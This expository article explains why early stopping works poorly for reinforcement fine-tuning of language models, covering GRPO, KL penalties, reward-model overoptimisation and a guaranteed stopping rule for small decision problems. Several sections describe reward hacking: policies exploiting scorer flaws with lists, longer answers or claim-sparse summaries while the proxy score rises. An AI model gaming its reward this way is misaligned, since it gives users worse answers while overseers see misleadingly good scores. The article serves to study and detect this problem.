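# Why early stopping is hard to transfer to reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

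## How early stopping works, and what a reinforcement fine-tuning run changes

Early stopping is a method for deciding how long to train a neural network. The developer periodically measures the network's performance on data held back from training and ends the run when that performance stops improving. This guards against overfitting, in which a network keeps getting better at its training examples while getting worse at new ones. Early stopping is simple, takes little compute, and has long been standard in supervised learning, where a network learns from fixed examples with known answers.

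Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. A model that can already write produces answers to prompts, a scorer grades each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it to make chatbots more helpful and to train models to reason through mathematics and programming problems. If a run goes on too long, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Early stopping, the apparent remedy, transfers badly because it relies on properties of the data and the score that a reinforcement run mostly lacks.

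Engineers also use "early stopping" to mean cutting off a reasoning model's work on a single answer when more thinking would probably not change it. This saves computation on that answer but doesn't change the model's weights, whereas ending a training run determines the weights that every later user gets.

### Stopping on a held-out score

*Early Stopping*, a guide by Lutz Prechelt, describes the basic method. The developer splits the available data into a training set and a validation set, for instance in a two-to-one ratio, and trains the network only on the training set. Every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the developer measures the average error on the validation set. As soon as that error is higher than at the previous check, the developer stops training and restores the weights from the previous check.

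Stopping at the first rise is too hasty for real curves, which wobble. In one of Prechelt's examples the validation error passed through 16 local minima before severe overfitting set in at about epoch 400, and the best point was epoch 205. The usual repair is patience: the rule puts up with a set number of evaluations without improvement before it ends the run. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, give the exact form. Let $v(t)$ be the validation score at evaluation $t$, with higher values better, and let $T$ be the patience. Training stops at the first $t > T$ for which

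$$v(t-T) \ \ge \max_{t-T < j \le t} v(j),$$

that is, when none of the last $T$ evaluations has beaten the one before them. A tie does not count as an improvement. The developer then keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest score seen so far, which is usually not the last one.

Together AI, which rents out computing power for training models, has built this rule into its fine-tuning service. Its documentation page, *Early stopping*, describes a 120-step job with ten planned evaluations and a patience of two. The lowest loss was 0.4213, at step 48. The other losses in this table are invented to show how the rule is applied.

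| Step | Held-out loss | Best so far | Evaluations without improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5120 | 0.5120 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.4610 | 0.4610 | 0 |
| 36 | 0.4345 | 0.4345 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.4213 | 0.4213 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.4239 | 0.4213 | 1 |
| 72 | 0.4301 | 0.4213 | 2 |

At step 72 the count reaches two. The service halts the job, delivers the step-48 checkpoint and refunds the 48 steps that never ran.

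The rule uses one number to decide both when to end the run and which checkpoint to keep. Even in supervised learning, a score can be good for one decision and bad for the other. Apicella and colleagues trained small classifiers on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs and measured how far the chosen checkpoint fell short of the best test result anywhere in the run. One comparison used networks trained on cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and judged by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every class equally. When training ran to the end and validation macro-F1 only picked the checkpoint, the shortfall at the 95th percentile was 17.1%, the smallest of any criterion tried. When macro-F1 also ended the run, with a patience of 20 epochs, the shortfall was 43.4%, the largest. With validation cross-entropy, the shortfall was similar in both uses (31.2% and 33.5%). A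 likely reason is that macro-F1, like a pass-or-fail reward, is coarse. It changes only when a predicted class changes, so it can stay flat for 20 epochs while the loss is still falling.

### What the rule depends on

In supervised training, the validation score measures the same quantity as the training loss, and the data are fixed. For a language model, the training loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, and the validation loss is the same formula applied to other examples. If the training loss falls while the validation loss rises, the model is failing to generalise, since the gap has few other possible explanations. The theory of early stopping also relies on fixed data. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves that a very wide pretrained transformer, fine-tuned on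 $N$ fixed examples of a regression task and stopped at the right time, has a squared error of order at most $N^{-1/2}$. The stopping time depends on the noise in the labels and on a matrix computed from the examples, so the dataset must exist before training starts.

Early stopping also requires the noise in the validation measurement to be small relative to the real changes between checkpoints. Repeatedly measuring a frozen checkpoint's held-out loss gives the same result. The remaining error comes from the limited size of the validation set, and much of it cancels when the developer compares two checkpoints, because both are evaluated on the same examples.

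A real validation curve can have many minima, like the 16 in Prechelt's example, rather than the single one in the textbook picture. Early stopping still works because the first good minimum is seldom much worse than the later ones. Over 1,296 runs on 12 problems, Prechelt found that slower stopping criteria improved generalisation by about 4% on average but took about four times as long. Stopping somewhat too soon therefore does little harm in supervised learning.

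Finally, the score takes little work to compute. The software runs the model once on each held-out example and adds up the losses, without generating or judging any outputs.

### One step of reinforcement fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, set by the weights $\theta$. The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-documented example of how a step works. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone.

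1. The algorithm draws 32 questions, such as mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The policy writes 16 complete answers to each question, 512 in all. Each complete answer is a rollout.
3. A program scores every rollout for a correct final answer and for the required format.
4. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the rollout did than a baseline.
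5. An update to the weights makes the tokens in rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those in rollouts with negative advantages less probable.

The updated policy then generates the next answers. To save time, DeepSeek generated the answers for 16 steps at once. The run lasted 10,400 steps.

The advantage comes from an algorithm called GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of $G$ rollouts to the same prompt with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

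$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a useful step and a pointless detour in the same correct answer get equal credit.

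Steps like this one push the policy towards a larger value of an objective that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model, usually its starting point. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the policy, measured in nats. At 2 nats, those answers are about seven times as probable under the policy as under the reference, taking the geometric average. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty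 for moving. With $\beta = 0.1$, a divergence of 5 nats cancels half a point of reward. The choice of $\beta$ varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference policy every 400 steps. Wang and colleagues list newer recipes that drop the term, including those for OLMo 3 and Magistral.

The reward $r$ can come from two kinds of scorer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Its prediction is the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a checker, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests. In both cases, training optimises a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the designers want, and experimenters have to approximate it with a scorer they trust more. A reward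 model is a proxy because it only imitates human judgement. An answer key comes much closer to the true reward on a mathematics problem, though it can mark a lucky guess as correct.

### Where the conditions fail

Wang and colleagues also put supervised and reinforcement training into one formula. In both, the update is a sum of terms of the form (coefficient) × $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, each of which raises or lowers the probability of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning takes its answers from a fixed file and always uses a coefficient of 1, while reinforcement fine-tuning takes them from the policy itself and uses a coefficient that depends on the score.

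Reinforcement fine-tuning makes the training loss a poor guide to progress. GRPO's objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, then subtracts the KL penalty. When the model is updated on fresh rollouts, that ratio is 1. Because the advantages in a group always sum to zero, the loss then equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence, regardless of how good the answers are, and it can rise during a healthy run. A falling loss is not a reliable sign of progress either. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *EvalStop*, a paper on cloud platforms that run many RLHF jobs, that training loss keeps falling throughout reward hacking, in which a model earns a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the task.

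Developers can monitor the reward on held-out prompts, but the model generates new answers to them and a proxy still scores those answers. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, distinguishes overfitting from overoptimisation. In overfitting, one metric gives different results on two sets of data. In overoptimisation, the model improves on the proxy, even on new prompts, while the proxy diverges from the true goal. A held-out reward from the same scorer can therefore reveal that a model has memorised its prompts, but not that it has learned to give answers that the scorer wrongly rewards. As a result, the true reward can rise and then fall without a peak in the monitored curve. Memorisation may be the smaller danger, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, went through its questions only 1.6 times.

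The measurement is also noisier, because the policy samples its answers. If the policy answers each of 200 held-out prompts once and its true success rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which can easily exceed the difference between neighbouring checkpoints.

The assumption of a single minimum (here a single peak, since reward should rise) may also fail. The reward usually arrives only at the end of an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, and on a hard problem nearly every group of sampled answers may be all wrong, which leaves every answer in those groups with zero advantage. The curve can then stay flat for a long time before it rises, and a patience of two evaluations would end the run too early. Changes to the set-up also affect the curve. Performance jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at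 step 8,200. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) found that an apparent plateau in validation accuracy can also precede further gains in systems that improve by rewriting their own prompts without changing the weights.

Getting the score also takes a lot of computation, because evaluating a reasoning model means generating whole answers token by token. At the shorter of DeepSeek's two length limits, 512 answers could come to 16.8 million tokens. Measuring the true reward takes even more resources if it requires human raters or a larger model.

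The KL penalty adds a difficulty that the basic supervised recipe does not have, because the reward and the penalised objective may peak at different steps. Changing $\beta$ or replacing the reference policy also changes the objective, and with it the right step to stop.

How serious these problems are depends on the scorer. In RLVR with a sound answer key, held-out accuracy is close to the true reward, so the developer mainly faces noise, plateaus and cost, whereas in RLHF the score itself may be unreliable.

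Commercial services divide in much the same way. In December 2026, Together AI's automatic early-stopping rule covered supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), with no mention of reinforcement jobs. DPO also learns from human preferences, but it uses a fixed file of answer pairs, one preferred and one rejected, so it has an ordinary loss that the service can measure on held-out pairs. (Lambert notes that such methods can still overoptimise, which this kind of held-out loss may not reveal.) For reinforcement learning, the company has a separate product, described in Together AI's *Together Post-Training*. Customers write the training loop and the reward themselves and compare the saved checkpoints side by side. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. According to its guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a job on that platform runs until the training data run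 out or the customer stops it at a chosen checkpoint. The service described in Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* pauses jobs automatically once training and grading have cost $5,000.

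## Reward models: the true peak that the training score does not show

To pick the best checkpoint from an RLHF run, a developer has to know when a rising score no longer means better answers. Asking human raters at many points in the run is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters. They could then track both the reward used in training and the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

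### A reward model in place of human raters

The experiment, run at OpenAI, started from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues called it the gold model and defined its score as the true reward. The rest of the set-up copied ordinary RLHF:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers held back for testing.
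2. On the other 90,000 they trained proxy reward models of different sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, then the standard algorithm for RLHF), and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

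One of the paper's examples shows this for a single prompt, using best-of-n sampling, a simpler method in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000 answers, it picked a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

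### The fitted law and its peak

The KL divergence from the starting policy grew steadily during these runs, so it can serve as a clock. Let $d$ be its square root, and set the gold score of the starting policy to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs and the logarithm is natural. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

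$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right).$$

The second derivative, $-b/d$, is negative, so this is a maximum. The gold score there is $b\,d^*$. It falls back to its starting value at $d = e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The constant $a$ was the same for every proxy size, while $b$ shrank as the proxy grew, so larger proxies have later and higher peaks. The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though these were the only two sizes tested.

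The stopping point depends exponentially on $a/b$, so it is sensitive to small errors in the fit. The values below are invented, and all use $a = 1$.

| $b$ | Peak $d^*$ | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak | KL where the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 5.92 | 35.0 | 2.13 | 259 |
| 0.40 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 0.44 | 3.57 | 12.7 | 1.57 | 94 |

Raising $b$ by 10%, from 0.40 to 0.44, moves the peak from 20 nats to 13. Missing the new peak by this much lowers the gold score only slightly, because the curve is flat near its top. A developer who stopped at 20 nats when $b$ was 0.44 would end with a gold score of 1.52 instead of 1.57, a loss of 3%. Stopping at 35 nats would lose 18%. The same flatness makes the peak hard to locate from noisy measurements.

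The formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the very start of a run. Gao and colleagues chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and two similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. It fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The choice matters for a stopping rule because curves that nearly agree over a range of data can peak at different points. For example, a quadratic drawn through the starting point of the $b = 0.40$ curve and its values at 4 and 16 nats stays within about 4% of that curve between 4 and 16 nats, but peaks at 13 nats instead of 20.

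A developer faces a more basic obstacle, since fitting either curve requires measurements of the true reward. The proxy score cannot replace them, because in these runs it grew roughly in proportion to $d$ and showed no change at the point where the gold score began to fall.

### Why held-out prompts do not reveal the peak

Tracking the reward on held-out prompts does not help locate the true peak, because the same reward model scores them. Its score is the true reward plus an error, $\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + e(x,y)$, so a style of answer that makes $e$ large will also get a high score on new prompts.

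In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observed such a style spreading when they trained an assistant against reward models built from human judgements of helpfulness. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. After reinforcement learning against most of these reward models, roughly half of the policy's answers to validation prompts contained lists.

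Anthropic measured the resulting error against human judgments in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers compared checkpoints from a run, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. They also computed the ratings implied by the reward model's scores on held-out prompts. These implied ratings were clearly too high. A good part of the gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the held-out prompts, so the reward model's errors account for only some of it.

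Memorisation is a poor explanation for the decline, because quality fell before the model had seen any example twice. Most of Rafailov and colleagues' runs with a loose KL constraint reached their best quality within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

A reward model's test accuracy does not help much either. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, differing only in their random seeds. On ordinary validation data from the summarisation and helpfulness tasks, the accuracies within each group had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two of these models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

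It's tempting to think of $e$ as random noise, but Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved noise would not produce a peak at all. Let $X$ be the true reward of an answer, and let the proxy be $\hat X = X + Z$, where the noise $Z$ is independent of $X$ and both are normally distributed. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

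If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward. The proxy promises too much, but the true reward never falls, and there would be no reason to stop early except cost. (The same holds approximately if $Z$ is confined to a narrow range instead of being normal.)

Since the gold score did fall, either the noise breaks these assumptions or something else caused the fall. The researchers think the main cause is that optimisation leads the policy to produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose that longer answers were better throughout that data. The reward model would then learn to score longer answers higher, and would keep doing so far beyond the point where length helps. On this reading, noise lowers the constant $a$ by wasting part of the optimisation, whereas unfamiliar answers account for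 most of $b$ and hence for the peak.

### A second reward model as the validation set

If the reward model is at fault, validation requires a separate, held-out reward model. Bai and colleagues used one in the closest RLHF equivalent of a training/validation split. They divided about 140,000 human comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They then trained the policy against a "train" model and used a "test" model from the other half to score its answers during training.

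They repeated this at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy was trained with the 52-billion-parameter train model, and in the other, each policy was trained with a train model of its own size. All seven test models scored every policy. The train and test scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the train model gave the higher average score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

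This gives the developer a validation curve with little extra computation, because the policy's answers already exist and a second network only has to score them. The developer could then apply a patience rule to the test score. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, which ends a job after two consecutive falls in an outside evaluation score. It caught 99% of the reward-hacking runs, but only in a simulator whose curves they had modelled on Gao's. The two scores separate at the 150,000-sample mark, but that is not a stopping point, because the test score may keep rising more slowly for some time.

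The more serious weakness, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge, is that the two models can share errors. If both overrate confident answers, a policy that learns to sound confident will raise both scores, and the test score will keep rising after true quality has peaked. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's split understated the problem because both of its reward models started from networks pretrained on the same text. Their experiment supports this. They pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds and made several reward models from each. When they selected the answers that one reward model scored highest, models from the same pretraining run scored those answers considerably higher than models from other runs did.

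A test reward model also scores the policy too highly when it shares preference data with the reward model used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on them. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more reward hacking. A useful test model should therefore come from a different pretraining run and, where possible, be trained on different data. This still doesn't remove errors in the labels. If raters consistently prefer answers that only look right, every reward model trained on their choices will learn that preference. Gao's experiment excludes this problem because its labels are correct by definition.

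### Training against several reward models at once

Instead of keeping a second reward model back, a developer can use several during training and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this in a copy of Gao's set-up built from openly available models. To imitate disagreement among human raters, they also ran a version in which they flipped 25% of the labels. Their ensembles had five members, trained on identical data with different random seeds, and they compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_5$:

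- the mean;
- the worst case, $\min_i R_i$;
- the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the five scores.

Suppose an answer exploits a flaw in one of five reward models and scores 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, while an honest answer scores 1.2 on all five. The exploit has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1.2. Its worst-case score is 0.9, and its score with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ is 1.08, so both of these rules rank the honest answer higher.

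The two cautious rules removed the decline in best-of-n sampling, up to the limit of 12,500 answers per prompt, but only reduced it with PPO. Combining them with a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline in PPO without a notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty 20 times as strong and produced a clearly worse policy.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion using human preference data. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in the final training stage, and both beat single reward models. But all the members tended to reward the same wrong things. In the summarisation task, training against an ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since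 a summary with few claims contains few mistakes. Far from the training data, the members extrapolate in the same direction, so their agreement there is not evidence that their scores are right.

Disagreement among the ensemble members is therefore of limited use as a stopping signal. In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance among members grew about two and a half times when the policy optimised the mean reward, and by only about 20% under the variance penalty. A developer could treat a sharp rise as a warning. But low variance does not bound the error, and a stopping rule needs such a bound to offer a guarantee.

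### How much divergence the preference data can support

Gao's law describes a given reward model and does not predict how the stopping point should move when the developer collects more preference data. When Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data helped, but the law's constants followed no clean pattern.

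In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing relation. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. The developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move at most $K$ nats from the reference policy. They prove that the gain in true reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

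$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A policy that stays within $K$ nats of one that ignores the rewards cannot gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. The data also limit the gain. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the labels contain no information about answers that were not compared. At best, the policy picks the best of those $2pM$, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ in expectation. The paper also shows that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the bound.

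The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons raises it by about 0.7 nats, and a tenfold increase raises it by about 2.3. Past that divergence, the theorem predicts that the true reward levels off rather than falls. The true reward falls because the reward model uses its data imperfectly and scores unfamiliar answers incorrectly.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data for that proxy barely distinguish the two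 logarithmic forms. For the larger proxies, also with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better.

The researchers selected or reweighted answers from the fixed reference policy, without training a policy or using human labels. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a stopping point from the formula, such as 8 nats, can't be transferred directly from one method to the other. The slow growth may carry over.

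If it does, collecting more comparisons of the same kind does little to postpone the peak, and holding some back does little harm. Splitting 140,000 comparisons into two halves, as Anthropic did, lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 3% and provides a second reward model that can serve as a validation set.

The theorem assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers breaks that assumption, and it may work much better. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for a developer who trains a fresh reward model for each of $k$ equal stages of the run. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances $d$ add up, the peak moves to $d = k\exp(a/b-1)$. With two stages, the peak in the example above would move from 20 nats to 80. They did not test this, but Bai and colleagues had already run a relevant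 experiment. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from their initial model, and another on an equally large mixture in which a third of the comparisons came from policies already trained with RLHF and another third from answers that an earlier reward model had selected. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

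## A stopping rule with a guarantee, in small decision problems

A test reward model or an ensemble can show a developer that a policy has been trained too far, but neither guarantees that the true reward hasn't already fallen. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule with that guarantee. The rule doesn't require measuring the true reward during training, but the developer must supply a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward can disagree. The paper tests the rule in decision problems small enough to solve exactly.

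### Policies as points in a polytope

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and probabilities for which state follows each action. In a gridworld, for example, the states are squares on a board and the actions are moves. At each step, the policy selects an action $a$ in the current state $s$, and the action yields a reward $R(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

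A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The expected total reward is then a weighted sum,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The expected reward is linear in $\eta$, so if one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its expected reward lies halfway between theirs. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners are the occupancy measures of policies that never randomise.

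Training moves a point through this polytope. Because the reward is linear, it rises fastest in the same direction everywhere inside the polytope. The proxy and the true reward each have such a direction, and the angle between these directions measures how much the two rewards disagree. At 0°, the rewards rank all policies identically. Below 90°, a step straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

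### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Suppose a policy answers two equally common questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. Let $x$ be the probability that it answers A to the first question and $y$ the probability that it answers A to the second. The possible policies fill a square, which is a scaled copy of the polytope with the same angles. Let the expected proxy reward be $2x + y$ and the true reward $2x - y$. The proxy is right about the first question and wrong about the second. The two rewards rise fastest in the directions $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, which are 53° apart.

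Training starts in the centre and follows steepest ascent, moving in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest. The last column shows a different true reward, which is used later.

| Point on the path | $(x, y)$ | Proxy $2x+y$ | True reward $2x-y$ | Alternative true reward $x+2y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Path reaches the wall | (1, 0.75) | 2.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
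| End of training | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Before $x$ reaches the wall at $x = 1$, the improvement on the first question outweighs the damage on the second. At the wall, the first question can't improve any more, so any further rise in the proxy must come through $y$, which lowers the true reward.

Larger problems have many walls, and the path bends at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that along a path of steepest ascent, the angle between the current step and the proxy's own direction never shrinks, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training goes on. Stopping at the right moment avoids the fall but doesn't lead to the best policy. In the example, the best policy is $(1, 0)$, with a true reward of 2, and the path never goes near it.

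### The rule and why it works

Let $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots$ be the successive policies, $\hat R$ the proxy, and $\varphi$ the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. The rule stops at the first $i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} \;<\; \sin(\varphi)\,\lVert M\hat R \rVert,$$

and keeps $\pi_i$. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance travelled in the polytope. On the right, $M\hat R$ is the part of the proxy that points along the polytope, since the rest cannot affect how policies rank. Its length is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise.

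Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the latest step and the proxy's direction. The gain per unit of distance is $\lVert M\hat R\rVert\cos\alpha$. If a true reward lies within an angle $\varphi$ of the proxy, its angle to the step can be as large as $\alpha + \varphi$. The step therefore lowers at least one such reward exactly when $\alpha + \varphi > 90°$, which is equivalent to the rule's stopping condition, $\cos\alpha < \sin\varphi$.

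In the example, the fastest possible rate is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, and the path keeps this rate until it reaches the wall. Along the wall the rate drops to 1. With $\varphi = 53°$ the threshold is 1.79, so training stops at the wall, where the true reward peaks. If the developer wrongly assumed a limit of 20°, the threshold would be 0.76, so training would continue to the corner and the true reward would fall from 1.25 to 1.

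This rule ends the run while the proxy is still rising, whereas ordinary early stopping waits until the score stops improving. It stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance covered drops. On a path of steepest ascent, this rate never recovers once it drops, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that in this case the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward. On other paths the rate may recover, so the rule may stop too soon, but it still prevents a fall in true reward.

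### The price of stopping cautiously

The rule stops as soon as any reward within the limit could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. Suppose the true reward in the example is $x + 2y$, which is 37° from the proxy on the other side. The proxy looks the same as before, and 37° is within the limit of 53°, so the rule stops at the wall again and a third of the possible gain is lost.

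Karwowski and colleagues measured this loss in small problems: square grids with sides of up to 14 squares, some with a cliff, trees up to nine levels deep, and problems with random transitions between up to 512 states. For each problem they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then computed the policy at 27 levels of optimisation pressure, from nearly random behaviour to nearly full optimisation of the proxy. The two training methods they used gave similar results.

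In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true reward fell after its peak. The falls were larger and began earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward. The number of states made no significant difference. The rewards were drawn at random, so the 19.3% doesn't predict how often a carefully designed proxy will fail.

When the researchers gave the rule the correct angle, it prevented the fall in every case. The table shows how much true reward was lost by using the rule under one of the two training methods.

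| Environment | Mean loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

Within each environment, losses ranged from nearly total to negative, with negative losses meaning that stopping early left the policy better off. Some loss was expected because in four out of five cases there was no fall to prevent. Even when there was a fall, the rule often lost more than it saved. In a straight-line fit to those cases, stopping early helped on average only when the fall exceeded about 21% of the gap between the worst and best possible policies, though individual cases varied widely. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method when avoiding a fall is essential.

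A developer who can improve the proxy doesn't have to end the run when the rule triggers. The researchers also describe a procedure that pauses the run, obtains a more accurate proxy with a smaller limit on its angle, and continues. They prove that it ends at the best policy for the true reward, provided that the limit can be shrunk towards zero. This is a reason to choose when to collect new human comparisons, rather than collect them on a fixed schedule.

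### What a language-model run lacks

The rule requires an occupancy measure, a limit on the proxy's error and a path that resembles steepest ascent. A chatbot that answers one prompt at a time seems to meet the first requirement. Its states are prompts, its actions are whole answers, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact probability of any answer.

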